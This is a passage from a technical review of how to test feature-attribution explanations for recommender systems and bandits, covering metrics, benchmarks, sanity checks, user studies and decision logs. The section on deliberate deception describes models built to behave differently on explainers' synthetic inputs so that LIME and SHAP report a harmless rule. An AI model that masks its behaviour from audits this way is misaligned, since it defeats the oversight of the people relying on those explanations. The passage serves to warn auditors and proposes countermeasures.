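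Replacing a feature's value to remove it often gives the model an input unlike any in its training data. The score may then fall because the input is unusual, not because the model relied on the feature. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) tested 11 ways of replacing pixels, such as black, blur-like local averages and noise, with more than 15 attribution methods on an image network. No replacement both removed the information and kept the images close to realistic ones. The ranking of attribution methods in the deletion test also changed depending on the replacement.

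Insertion gave steadier rankings, but that was because it starts from a fully blank image, and 80% of its score came from images far outside the training data. The problem may be milder for viewing histories, since someone could have watched only three films, but a context with half its features blanked out may be impossible.

The choice of replacement can decide the winner even when the model is linear. On a daytime visit with a child profile and a recent thriller, Cartoon's predicted reward is 0.40. An attribution with an all-zero baseline gives the child profile +0.25, the time of day 0 and the recent thriller −0.05. With the average visit as the baseline, the shares are +0.20, −0.10 and −0.035. The two attributions put the last two features in opposite orders, and the deletion test gives these averages over its three steps:

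| Order of replacement | Replacing with 0 | Replacing with the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Child profile, time of day, recent thriller | **0.167** | 0.278 |
| Child profile, recent thriller, time of day | 0.183 | **0.257** |

Each attribution scores best on the test that shares its baseline. Picard and colleagues prove a general version of this for linear models. Integrated gradients and several similar methods are optimal when the test replaces values with zero, and methods based on plain gradients are optimal when it adds uniform noise. A deletion test therefore partly measures whether the test and the attribution use the same baseline.

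Correlated features cause a different failure, because one can stand in for another. Suppose Cartoon's reward model adds 0.25 if either the child profile or the children's tablet is active, and both are active on an evening visit with no recent thriller. Removing only one of them doesn't change the score. Removing the profile, the tablet and then the evening produces scores of 0.65, 0.40 and 0.20, an average of 0.42. Removing the evening first produces 0.45, 0.45 and 0.20, an average of 0.37. The ranking that puts the evening first does better on the test because its average is lower, even though the presence of a child adds more to the score than the evening does. Treating the two linked features as one would fix this example, but a viewing history contains too many overlapping films for the operator to group them all by hand.

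A final objection is that removal tests favour methods designed around removal. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) presents an attribution method that directly optimises the areas under the insertion and deletion curves. SPINRec, covered earlier, keeps whichever candidate explanation scores best on a removal or restoration test. Optimising for removal is reasonable if faithfulness means predicting what happens under removal, but a high score then shows only that the method predicts those effects well. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) optimises the insertion score and then examines the network's hidden computation, because the score covers only inputs and outputs along one sequence of changes. A method can find pixels that raise the score without finding how the network reached its original answer.

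A tester can reduce this advantage by judging methods with a replacement value and a measure that none of them optimised. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* partly does this by evaluating with two kinds of replacement.

### Metrics for recommenders

In recommendation, the features under test are usually the items in a person's history. *A Counterfactual Framework for Learning and Evaluating Explanations for Recommender Systems* (Barkan, Bogina and colleagues, 2024) introduced LXR, which included the scoring network described earlier and a set of metrics. According to Varasteh and colleagues, training uses the recommender, with its weights frozen, to learn which removals would push the recommended item out of the top of the list. After training, LXR needs no new search for each explanation.

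The original metrics remove a history in fixed percentage steps and average the results. Nguyen and colleagues write the version based on rank as

POS-P@K = (1/T) Σₜ 1[rank of the item after step t ≤ K]

where T is the number of steps and the bracket equals 1 if the item is still in the top K. POS-P removes the most important history items first, so lower is better, as in the SPINRec tests. NEG-P removes the least important items first, so higher is better.

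Baklanov, Bogina and colleagues (2025), in *Refining Fidelity Metrics for Explainable Recommendations*, identify three faults in fidelity metrics. The metrics mix history items that support a recommendation with items that count against it. They average over the entire history, although an explanation will name only a few items. They also use a fixed percentage of the history, which is a different number of items for different people. In the datasets used by Nguyen and colleagues, a tenth of the average history is about half an item on Amazon and nearly ten films on MovieLens.

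To fix this, Baklanov and colleagues test explanations of a fixed length, using only supporting items. Barkan and colleagues give the formulas in their SPINRec paper. Here, x is the history, f(x) is the recommended item's score, and K is the number of history items named in the explanation. The history without those K items is x₋, and a history containing only them is x₊.

- **POS** = 1 if the recommended item is still among the top R after the removal, and 0 if not. Lower is better.
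- **DEL** = f(x₋) / f(x), the share of the score that survives the removal. Lower is better.
- **INS** = f(x₊) / f(x), the share of the score that the named items produce alone. Higher is better.
- **CDCG** = 1 / log₂(1 + the item's rank after the removal). Lower is better.

The same formulas work on context features. On the visit with all three features present, Cartoon scores 0.60. The table shows tests of three explanations, each naming one feature. The tests set removed features to 0, apply the suitability limit before ranking, and use R = 1.

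| Feature named | DEL | INS | POS | CDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child profile | 0.35/0.60 = 0.58 | 0.45/0.60 = 0.75 | 0 | 0.63 |
| Evening | 0.40/0.60 = 0.67 | 0.40/0.60 = 0.67 | 1 | 1 |
| Recent thriller | 0.65/0.60 = 1.08 | 0.15/0.60 = 0.25 | 1 | 1 |

The evening scores almost as high as the child profile on DEL and INS, which is correct for Cartoon's predicted reward. The two features differ on POS and CDCG because Cartoon loses its place only when the child profile is removed. An operator who reports a single "fidelity score" should therefore state which of these quantities it measures.

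Nguyen and colleagues largely reproduced LXR's lead when they reran the older metrics. For matrix factorisation and top-five lists on MovieLens, LXR was slightly better at finding the films that mattered, with a POS-P of 0.153 against 0.166 for a LIME variant and 0.209 for ACCENT. But the LIME variant was best at recognising films that didn't matter, with a NEG-P of 0.635 against LXR's 0.533. LXR's POS-P had a standard deviation of 0.24 across explanations, far more than the gap between methods, so the method with the best average may well do worse on any particular recommendation.

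The LIME variant also did surprisingly well. In the SPINRec tests, which used the same data and the same type of recommender, a LIME variant trailed far behind on a similar measure. Nguyen and colleagues retuned every method for their benchmark, which may explain much of the difference, so a method's fidelity ranking seems to depend a good deal on who tuned it.

*On the Relationship* (2022) reports that explainers scored worse on standard metrics when the recommendations were more accurate, across two recommenders and data from MovieLens and Yelp. The paper concludes that correct predictions are harder to explain. Another possibility is that a good recommendation often has many supporting items in the user's history, so removing a few cannot displace it. The explanation would then score worse because the recommendation had so much support.

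### A benchmark for sequential recommenders

Sequential recommenders read a history in order and predict the next action. Pandey, Katariya and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Benchmark of Explainable Methods for Temporal Attribution in Sequential Recommendation*, tested ten attribution methods on them, with a design meant to avoid unfamiliar inputs. The older way to avoid them is to remove the top-ranked features from the data and retrain, which is expensive and has to happen again for every attribution method. Pandey and colleagues, who work at Capital One, train only one extra model:

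1. Train model A on complete histories, and use it to compute the attributions.
2. Train model B, with the same architecture, on histories in which each interaction has a 5% chance of being blanked out.
3. Sort each history by model A's attributions and divide it into groups of 5%, from most to least important.
4. Blank out one group at a time and record model B's predicted probability for the target.
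5. Average the attributions and the probabilities for each group over all test histories, then correlate them.

With φ_g for the average attribution of group g, y_g for the average probability when that group is blank, and bars for the means over groups, the score is

c_f = Σ (φ_g − φ̄)(y_g − ȳ) / √[ Σ (φ_g − φ̄)² × Σ (y_g − ȳ)² ]

A value near −1 means that blanking out more important groups lowers the probability more. Random attributions score close to 0.

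The tests used KuaiRand, a short-video dataset on which the model predicts whether someone will watch for at least 18 seconds, and MovieLens, on which it predicts the next film. The table shows most of the results. The first six methods explain a convolutional network. Grad-CAM combines gradients with the network's internal feature maps. Attention tracing follows the attention weights a Transformer gives each past interaction, and Grad-SAM multiplies those weights by gradients. SASRec is a Transformer designed for recommendation, and TimeSliver is a model that produces its own attributions.

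| Method | Videos, 100 steps | Videos, 1,000 steps | MovieLens, 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −0.97 | −0.91 | −0.95 |
| GradientSHAP | −0.99 | −0.94 | −0.79 |
| DeepLIFT | −0.98 | −0.93 | −0.80 |
| Kernel SHAP | −0.98 | −0.82 | −0.87 |
| LIME | −0.58 | −0.22 | −0.90 |
| Grad-CAM | +0.07 | +0.46 | +0.02 |
| Attention tracing, plain Transformer | +0.93 | +0.18 | −0.95 |
| Attention tracing, SASRec | +0.38 | +0.14 | −0.03 |
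| Grad-SAM, plain Transformer | −0.83 | −0.31 | −0.99 |
| Grad-SAM, SASRec | −0.95 | −0.98 | −0.90 |
| TimeSliver | −0.96 | −0.89 | −0.84 |

Raw attention is unreliable. On the shorter video histories, the plain Transformer attended most to the interactions whose removal lowered the probability least. Integrated gradients did well everywhere. Pandey and colleagues also recommend GradientSHAP as one of the most faithful methods in all settings, but it did worse than LIME, Kernel SHAP and TimeSliver on MovieLens.

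The paper attributes Grad-SAM's decline on long histories to attention spreading evenly over more interactions. That can't be the full explanation, since Grad-SAM reached −0.98 on SASRec with 1,000 steps. The decline on the plain Transformer was also uneven, with scores of −0.95 at 300 steps, −0.37 at 500, −0.67 at 750 and −0.31 at 1,000.

To test stability, Pandey and colleagues blanked out 5% to 25% of each history at random and compared the attributions of the remaining interactions before and after. None of the methods that had passed the faithfulness test lost more than 25% of its agreement, and integrated gradients, GradientSHAP and a variant of DeepLIFT lost the least. To test for popularity bias, they correlated each item's frequency in the training data with its average attribution. The correlations ranged from −0.15 to +0.11, which suggests no strong bias towards popular items.

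The benchmark handles unfamiliar inputs better than ordinary deletion does, but model B is not the model being explained. Two networks with the same architecture and data can rely on different interactions, so a poor score could mean either that the attribution misdescribes model A or that model B works differently. The blank is also a zero vector, the same baseline that the gradient and perturbation methods used, which gives those methods the advantage that Picard and colleagues describe.

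The averaging in step 5 matters more for explaining single recommendations. With 100 interactions, c_f is a correlation over just 20 points, each averaged over the test set. A method can score −0.97 while misranking the interactions in many individual histories, provided the errors cancel. A correlation also doesn't measure the size of the effect, so the score would be equally good whether blanking out the top group lowered the probability by 0.2 or by 0.002.

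### Tests with a known answer

Testers can avoid removing features by creating a problem where they know which features matter, as with the synthetic bandit data in the Roblox study described earlier. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) similarly uses images that contain two objects, only one of which determines the label. The methods it tested highlighted the right object. However, a model may not use the same features that generated the labels. If the tablet and the child profile always occur together, a model may learn from the tablet even if the tester generated the rewards from the profile. An attribution that credits the tablet would then fail the test despite being faithful to the model.

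*F-Fidelity* (2024) tests the metrics themselves. It damages a good explainer on purpose and checks whether a metric ranks the damaged version lower. The correct ranking is therefore known without knowing the correct explanation. Earlier metrics often recovered this ranking less well than the one the paper proposes. Before trusting any metric, an operator could run this check with little effort, for example by shuffling part of an attribution and checking that its score gets worse.

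### Randomised models

The best-known check of the late 2010s tests whether an explanation depends on the model at all. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, either layer by layer or all at once, and compared the explanations before and after. For a linear model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, a gradient explanation is (w₁, w₂), so new weights must give a new explanation. A second check retrains the model on shuffled labels, which leaves no real relationship between inputs and labels to learn. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, two popular methods for images, did not depend on the model's parameters or training data, despite doing well on other metrics.

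Applied to a recommender, the check would catch an explainer that names the watched films closest in genre to the recommended one. Its explanations would sound sensible, but they would be the same for a recommender with random weights.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* later showed that the results of these sanity checks depend on the distribution of the data, and guided backpropagation passed in its two-object tasks. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the results also depend on how the tester randomises the weights. In its experiments, the rank correlation between explanations fell almost to zero once the last layer was randomised, and stayed there as more layers were randomised. Passing is weak evidence that an attribution matches what the model relies on, because an explainer that used the model's weights only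 to seed a random number generator would also pass.

### Disagreement and deliberate deception

When an explanation can't be checked directly, comparing it with others may not settle whether it is right. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna and colleagues compared popular methods by how many top features they shared and whether those features had the same order and sign. The methods often disagreed, and practitioners had no principled way to choose between them. Two attributions can also disagree because they answer different questions, in which case both can be right, as the section on baselines showed.

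Agreement between attribution methods is also weak evidence that they match what the model relies on. In Pandey and colleagues' benchmark, DeepLIFT and its SHAP variant had identical faithfulness scores in every setting because the variant's random baselines were all close to the zero baseline that DeepLIFT used. Their agreement therefore adds no evidence beyond what either method provides alone.

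A model can also be built to make its attributions misleading. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack and colleagues built classifiers that discriminated by race on real records but not on the artificial variants that the two methods create. This works because a classifier can often distinguish those variants from real records. In the family video service, an active tablet with an adult profile never occurs in real traffic. A reward model could use the child profile on every real visit and switch to a harmless rule whenever the tablet and child-profile features differ. With ten such pairs of features, all active, only about one random variant in a thousand could occur in real traffic, so LIME would mostly be explaining the harmless rule.

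A removal test that uses the same artificial contexts would confirm the false explanation. The conditional rule avoids this problem by drawing unknown features from matching visits. Comparing pairs of real visits that differ in the feature of interest also avoids it, although such pairs may be scarce.

### An impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit that a better metric could not remove. The limit concerns attribution methods that are both complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if the features' shares add up to the prediction minus the baseline. It is linear if, for a model without interactions, each feature's share depends only on that feature's part of the model.

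The theorem is about using a share to infer what happens near the current input. For example, a reward model might have one feature, the hours since someone's last visit, and predict a reward of 0.20 at the baseline of 0 hours and 0.50 at 12 hours. Completeness then requires the feature's share to be +0.30. The prediction could climb steadily through 12 hours and beyond, or it could peak at 0.60 after 8 hours and be falling when it reaches 0.50 at 12. A slightly longer gap would raise the predicted reward in the first case and lower it in the second, but the share is the same in both.

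Bilodeau and colleagues state the general result in terms of a guess. Someone sees only the attribution and guesses which of two behaviours the model has near the input, such as rising or falling. The specificity of the guessing rule is its lowest chance of being right over all models with one behaviour, and the sensitivity is the same for models with the other. The theorem is

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

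A coin flip achieves 0.5 for both, so no rule has a better guarantee. This result assumes that the feature takes a range of values, some of which appear in the baseline but lie outside the neighbourhood in question. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with simple piecewise-linear behaviour elsewhere, as ordinary neural networks can.

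Attribution methods might work better on trained networks than in the worst case over all possible models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing at telling whether to raise or lower a feature and whether the model was sensitive to it. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images.

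The experiment treated a larger positive share as a sign that the feature should be raised, which accounts for part of its result on raising or lowering features. But a share measured from the average is the feature's weight times its distance from the average, so even in a linear model the share has the opposite sign to the weight when the value is below average. On a daytime visit, the time of day has a share of −0.10 in Cartoon's prediction, although changing it to evening would raise the prediction. This may also explain why integrated gradients did better with every feature's minimum as the baseline than with its mean, since no value lies below the minimum. Many people read shares this way, so the experiment is a fair warning about practice. It is weaker evidence about what a careful reader could infer, and the theorem is the better guide to that.

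The theorem leaves several things possible. If the model is linear, its weights can be recovered from the shares. For very small changes, the gradient gives the right answer. For larger changes, an operator can simply run the model repeatedly. Bilodeau and colleagues show that if the output cannot change faster than L per unit of the feature, n random trials within a distance δ detect a sensitivity of at least ε with probability

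1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

and never raise a false alarm. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five trials detect it 92% of the time. The cost grows exponentially with the number of features that may change together, and ten need about 20,000 trials.

Yes-or-no features fall outside the theorem as stated because they have no nearby values to explore. They are also the easiest to test directly. For the family video service, three extra runs show the effect of changing each feature alone. The shares alone don't show this. In the bedtime example, evening had a share of zero but changed the prediction by 0.10 for either profile.

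### Testing explanations of choices and constraints

DEL, INS and the sequential benchmark all measure a predicted score, so they cannot validate a claim about why an item was chosen. Rank-based metrics come closer. POS and CDCG track one item's position in the list, while Nguyen and colleagues measure displacement across the whole list, with one version giving more weight to the top positions. On MovieLens, LXR displaced 75% of the items in top-five lists from matrix factorisation but scored 0.72 on the weighted version, so the items that remained tended to be those ranked higher. Varasteh and colleagues found no established metrics for explanations of why one item ranks above another, so they devised the reversal test described earlier.

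All of these rank items by the recommender's scores, which gives the wrong list if the service also applies rules. If the worked example above had ranked items by predicted reward without the suitability limit, Cartoon would have started in second place behind Thriller. Removing either the child profile or the evening would have left it there, and only removing the recent thriller would have moved it. POS would therefore have shown no difference between the child profile, which alone decided the choice, and the evening, which had nothing to do with it. The test has to run the same policy that served the visit, including its limits and its rule for missing features, and use the same random draw if the service explores.

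A behaviour attribution also needs both a deletion test and an insertion test. On this visit, the recent thriller's share of the probability of Cartoon was −0.28. Hiding the recent thriller while the other features remain known leaves that probability at 1, because the child profile is enough to guarantee Cartoon. In a deletion test, the recent thriller would therefore appear irrelevant. Revealing it when nothing else is known lowers the probability from 0.76 to 0.20, so an insertion test would detect its effect.

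For constraints, the nearest existing test is Afifi's test of constraint-anchored attribution, which looked for small changes to valid routing and scheduling problems that altered the network's choice. None of the metrics above is a comparable benchmark for recommenders, but the basic checks are simple for a rule on single items. To test whether the child profile drives Thriller's constraint score, the operator can switch the profile off, which lowers the score from 0.65 to 0.05. To test whether the limit was binding, the operator can score any items that the service had filtered out, then rerun the visit without the limit.

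A budget is harder to test, because lifting it for one visit barely changes anything. The operator has to replay the whole period without the budget and compare the choices.

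## What operators can do with these explanations

A faithful explanation helps a recommender's operator only if it bears on a decision the operator has to make. Maher and colleagues name three such decisions for marketers who run a bandit: whether it performs well enough to stay in production, whether to add or remove items, and whether its context features are worth having. Operators must also decide whether to loosen constraints and how to respond to complaints about individual recommendations.

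| Decision | Explanation that bears on it | Easy mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Keep or stop the system | Its reward compared with the best single item | Comparing it only with the old default |
| Drop a feature | Value gain after retraining, with the change in constraint violations | Ranking features by their attributions |
| Drop an item | The item's value gain | Counting how often the service shows it |
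| Loosen a constraint | Shadow price, or the reward a hard rule gives up | Counting the items it excludes |
| Investigate a complaint | Behaviour attribution, counterfactual and constraint check for that visit | Attributing the shown item's predicted reward |

Most of the research is about feature attributions, which directly inform only the last decision. The effect of adding a new feature or item is harder to judge. If the logs already contain an unused feature, the operator can retrain the model with it, but a new item has no logged rewards and needs a live trial.

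Operators who compare a recommender with the old default can mistake the gain from a better default item for a gain from using context. If the family video service had replaced a version that showed News to everyone, its reward would have risen by 80%, but showing Cartoon to everyone would have produced half of that increase.

### The Metica dashboard

Maher and colleagues built their dashboard at Metica, a London company that uses it commercially. In their mobile-game example, the top line shows the bandit's percentage uplift over the original offer, the number of players and the dollars spent per player. Below it, a table lists each price with its predicted spending and a range, the share of contexts in which that price is best, and an "expected benefit". A radar chart plots every context as a dot in the segment for its best price, and a bar chart shows the value gain of each context feature.

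Three marketing professionals each explored the dashboard in a 45-minute interview. They knew A/B testing well but had little experience with bandits. All three understood the headline uplift and relied on it alone when they said they would keep the bandit running.

None of them could say what "expected benefit" was compared with, even after extensive prompting. They guessed it was the original offer, then ruled that out because the original offer had its own benefit. The column gives an item's value gain, which compares the bandit with one that cannot show that item. In the family video service, Cartoon's expected benefit would be 0.095 and Thriller's 0.096, although the service shows Cartoon three times as often. Cartoon is easier to replace because News is a reasonable substitute on many visits.

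Two of the marketers used the bar chart of context features and reasoned that removing the weak ones would improve the bandit. The third ignored the chart and relied on experience of how players behave in different countries. In the family video service, the first two marketers' reasoning would lead an operator to remove the child profile, which is needed to apply the suitability limit.

We can learn very little about marketers in general from three interviews. All three marketers understood the headline, but even if they were a random sample, that result is consistent, at 95% confidence, with only 37% of marketers understanding it. None of the three understood "expected benefit", which is consistent with as many as 63% understanding it. Nobody tried a second design or measured whether the dashboard led to better decisions. The interviews are better evidence of a fault than of success, since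 a few confused readers are enough to show that a label needs rewriting.

Nobody could define one of the main off-policy estimates, so the fact that nobody distrusted the estimates is less reassuring than Maher and colleagues suggest. The marketers' requests were sounder. All three wanted to know whether the results were statistically significant, and two wanted the number of observations behind each figure.

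### A language model that reads the weights

The retail prototype in *Scalable and Interpretable Contextual Bandits* gives explanations in prose instead of charts. It chooses coupons for a retailer's members, using a logistic regression for each product category to predict whether a member will clip a coupon. The features include brand loyalty, season, discount and the time since the member's last purchase relative to their usual gap. The system records how each member's weights change and gives that history to a large language model, which writes a profile of the member. The sample profile describes a brand-loyal member who clips coupons when supplies run low and may be starting to buy in bulk.

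Changes in the weights are weak evidence for such a story. After each coupon, the system updates the weights by

w ← w + η(y − p)x

where p is the predicted probability, y is 1 if the member clipped the coupon, and η is the learning rate. Suppose η is 0.1, the prediction was 0.2, and a feature is two standard deviations above its mean. One clipped coupon then raises that feature's weight by 0.1 × 0.8 × 2 = 0.16. The prototype can also multiply updates after a clip by a factor above 1, which makes the jump larger. A language model could easily describe the result as a change in taste.

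Operators also cannot tell from the profile why a member saw a particular coupon. The system combines the category predictions into a probability p for each offer, then explores by drawing the offer's score from a Beta(κp, κ(1 − p)) distribution. With κ at 10, an offer with a probability of 0.2 outranks one with 0.3 in 29% of draws.

The prototype ran on part of a retailer's real transaction log, and the paper includes weight histories and a profile from that run. According to the paper, nobody has compared the system with other bandits, run it at production scale or studied how users and decision-makers perceive its output. Its claims that the profiles build trust and improve offers are therefore untested. A simple first test would be to simulate members with known preferences and check whether the profiles describe them correctly.

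### How data scientists read attributions

Technical training doesn't prevent people from misreading explanations. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists a model that predicted income. Each also received one of two explanation tools, either the SHAP software package or a display of a generalised additive model, which adds up one curve per feature. The researchers had built six common problems into the task. For example, they changed the age of 10% of high earners to 38, the average, to imitate careless handling of missing values.

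The participants noticed an average of 2.5 of the six problems, yet rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Four of the 11 questioned the resulting spike at age 38. One participant who did not question it said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Only three noticed that two features recorded the same information about education, the same problem that arises with the child profile and the tablet.

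In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, only 5.6% could accurately describe the score axis on a chart explaining a single prediction, and 55% did not understand it at all. Some respondents saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to matter most. They had less confidence in the model than those who saw the real charts, but they rated the explanations as equally reasonable and the model as equally ready to deploy.

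The 2020 research had no group without tools, so it could not show whether the tools helped. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues added such a group in *Interpretability Gone Bad* (2024), randomly assigning 119 machine-learning practitioners to work without an explanation tool, with static charts, or with an interactive dashboard from Microsoft or Google. Everyone answered five multiple-choice questions about similar income data.

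| | Correct answers | Time on the questions |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation tool | 59% | 20 minutes |
| Static charts | 42–44% | 4–5 minutes |
| Interactive dashboards | 41–42% | 3–5 minutes |

Two of the five options in each question counted as correct, so random guessing would have scored 40%, and people with the tools did barely better. The test was difficult because each question included a wrong answer that matched the most eye-catching part of a chart. The participants also had nothing at stake, and an operator whose revenue depends on the answer may look more carefully. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that attribution charts are harmless. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* cites an earlier experiment from 2019 that found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether predictions were correct.

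Recent work does little to fill the gap. In *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025), 37 practitioners judged whether Shapley-style highlights helped them understand a model's code and summaries. Their ratings measure perceived help, which can be far from real understanding, as Kaur and Nori's participants showed. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes the evidence from user studies as mixed, although explanations have sometimes reduced overreliance on a model.

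*Feature salience* (2026) disputes the usual assumption in debugging with attributions that a feature with a large share is informative about the outcome. It traces some of the assumption's appeal to a well-known case in which an attribution highlighted a photographer's watermark on pictures of horses. Only a separate check of the data established that the watermark was linked to one class of image. An operator should likewise treat a surprising share as a reason to look at the data.

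Monitoring is also difficult because ordinary choices about how to group a feature's values can change the explanation of the same model, as *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) shows. If an engineer replaces the hour of the visit with "evening" or "daytime" in the explanation, the feature's share may change even though the service's recommendations stay the same.

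### Explanations in daily work

Field experiments have real stakes, but the available ones don't isolate the effect of an explanation. In *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (2022), DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues studied employees of a fashion company who decided how many products to send to each store. The employees received recommendations from either an interpretable algorithm or an uninterpretable one that performed about as well. When they felt very uncertain, they accepted more recommendations from the uninterpretable algorithm and made better decisions with it.

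According to MIT Sloan's account of the study, interviews suggested that because the interpretable algorithm followed explicit rules, employees tried to diagnose any recommendation that looked odd, and often overruled it. DeStefano and colleagues call this overconfident troubleshooting. But respected coworkers had also helped develop and test the uninterpretable algorithm, which may have made people more willing to follow it. Operators should therefore check a suspected fault by rerunning the policy before overriding it.

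LinkedIn gives its sales staff explanations written as sentences. *CrystalCandle* (2021) describes software that takes the features with the largest attributions, groups related ones and inserts their values into sentence templates, such as one reporting how much views per job have changed. Grouping keeps the list from repeating the same fact in different versions. The templates still needed work because staff could not tell whether "distinct countries of job posts" meant where the viewers lived or where the employers were recruiting. Ten salespeople rated the recommendations 3.5 out of 5 on average.

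*Unlocking Sales Growth* (Jena, Yang and Tan, 2023) reports a six-month experiment with a later LinkedIn system that predicts which customers will spend more. Each salesperson saw scores and explanations for a random half of their accounts and nothing for the rest. Among salespeople who opened the tool at least once, renewal growth was 8.08% higher for the accounts with scores and explanations, with about 4,500 accounts in each group.

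This shows that the whole package had an effect, but no group received scores without explanations, so the explanations may have contributed nothing. The gain may also overstate the benefit to the company, because salespeople have limited time and may have spent less of it on other accounts to spend more on the scored ones.

### What a decision record must hold

To explain a decision later, an operator has to reconstruct it. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes a Microsoft service that ran contextual bandits for several companies. The service logged the context, the chosen action and that action's probability when it made each decision, and added the reward later. These four fields are enough for off-policy evaluation, but explaining the choice and its constraints requires more information.

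| Record | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Context features as the model received them, including their encoding and any filled gaps | Data may change after the visit |
| Versions of the reward model, constraint model and policy | Retraining changes the scores |
| Drawn weights, or the random seed | Reproduces Thompson sampling and other random choices |
| All candidate items, and those permitted | Shows what the rules removed |
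| Predicted rewards, constraint scores, limits, prices and remaining budgets | Shows whether a constraint was binding |
| Every item's probability, and whether the choice was exploratory | Separates a trial from an ordinary choice |
| The policy's pick and the item displayed | Reveals an override |

Deployments of the service show why these details matter. The news site MSN loaded a new model every five minutes, so the date alone would not identify the version behind a recommendation. Separate processes updated users' browsing histories and articles' click statistics, so a log that stored only references to this data could return different values later. MSN's editors also locked breaking stories in place, and typical systems recorded only the editors' choice.

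Agarwal and colleagues made random choices reproducible by seeding a new random number generator for each decision with the event and application identifiers. They also stored the policy's identifier and the order in which the learner processed its data, so they could recreate each trained policy. Early in the MSN deployment, the team correctly identified the cause of a faulty model only after it could fully reproduce decisions. Microsoft similarly advised Azure Personalizer users to archive models, learning policies and data.

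A seed takes less space than a full set of drawn weights, but it can reproduce them only while the operator still has the exact model and code. The operator can also use the stored context and model version to score items that a filter removed before scoring.

### Investigating a complaint about the cartoon

Suppose an adult complains that the family video service offered a cartoon one evening, just after they watched a thriller. The service explores in 10% of visits. A child profile was active, but the viewer doesn't mention it. An operator reviews the complaint a month later, when the thriller no longer counts as recent and the account is back on an adult profile.

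If the log holds only the time, the account and the item shown, the operator has to rerun the visit with current data. In the rerun, Cartoon scores 0.40, News 0.35 and Thriller 0.30, and the limit permits all three. The rerun picks Cartoon, which matches the complaint, so the operator has no reason to suspect a mistake. The resulting explanation is that Thriller scored too low because nobody had recently watched one, which the viewer knows is false. The operator might then give viewing history more weight, but this would not have helped, because the limit ruled out Thriller during the original visit.

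With a full record, the operator can work through the decision:

1. The policy's pick and the displayed item are both Cartoon, so no editor or later rule replaced it.
2. Cartoon had a probability of 0.95, and the record marks the choice as ordinary, so the service was not experimenting.
3. Thriller had the highest predicted reward but exceeded the suitability limit, so the limit was binding.
4. With the child profile switched off in the stored context, the same model version and policy choose Thriller.

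The operator can now ask who was watching. If an adult used the child's profile by accident, a clearer display of the active profile would help. If the viewer selected an adult profile and the service recorded the wrong one, the fault is in the data sent to the recommender. The operator should not loosen the limit in either case, because a change large enough to allow Thriller here would also allow it for every child whose account had a recent thriller.

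The operator can also use the records to see whether the complaint is part of a pattern, by checking how often people switch to an adult profile right after a visit in which the limit changed the choice.

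## What users are told and whether it helps them

The operator who investigated the cartoon complaint could read a log, but the viewer sees at most a short line such as "Recommended for your family". A faithful attribution provides the basis for that line but can still fail as an explanation. To be useful, an explanation must make sense to the viewer, help them predict what the service will do, and let them act on the choice or contest it.

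### Describing an agent and predicting it

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* tested both understanding and prediction. Its 124 participants, none of whom had taken an AI course, watched an agent play a simple strategy game. At each of 14 decisions, the agent chose which of four map quadrants to attack. Participants predicted its choice, then saw it along with any explanation their group received. One group saw reward bars, which use reward decomposition to split each option's predicted score into six types, such as damage to enemy forts. Another saw saliency maps, which brighten the objects that most affect the agent's predictions. A third saw both, and a fourth saw neither.

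Everyone then described in writing how the agent made decisions, and researchers scored the descriptions. People who saw both reward bars and saliency maps scored significantly higher than those who saw neither (p = 0.005). Across all four groups, people who saw reward bars outscored those who didn't (p = 0.012), while the advantage of seeing saliency maps could be due to chance (p = 0.086).

The bars also revealed a fault in the agent's predictions. The agent expected heavy penalties for damaging friendly units, although it attacked them only when it had no alternative. It had learned its predictions while still exploring, when it sometimes attacked friendly units at random, and the predictions still included those losses after exploration stopped. Only eight participants noticed the fault, and all of them had seen the bars.

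Better descriptions did not lead to better predictions. No group's accuracy improved over the 14 decisions. When the agent's choice went against intuition, all four groups did worse than the 25% expected from guessing. On three other decisions, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with none did best. Some people in the group with both tried to account for everything they had seen, and that group ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

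Participants made each prediction before seeing that decision's explanation, so the test measured whether earlier explanations helped with a new case. Viewers face the same problem when they try to predict what a service will show them next week. Fourteen decisions may be too few to learn from, but participants had eight minutes for most of them, far longer than viewers spend on a one-line explanation under a video.

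*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) added policy summaries to the reward bars. A policy summary shows the agent in a few situations where its choice of action makes the most difference to the predicted reward. The comparison groups saw situations drawn at random. In one study, 127 people judged agents driving on a simulated highway, and in another, 159 people judged agents playing Pacman. The agents had different priorities, and participants had to say which of two goals each agent prioritized, if either.

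Reward bars improved the answers in both studies, while summaries helped only in Pacman. Adding summaries to the bars made no significant difference overall. Septon and colleagues suggest that the combination helped when an agent's preference was slight, and give these rates of correct answers for two such cases:

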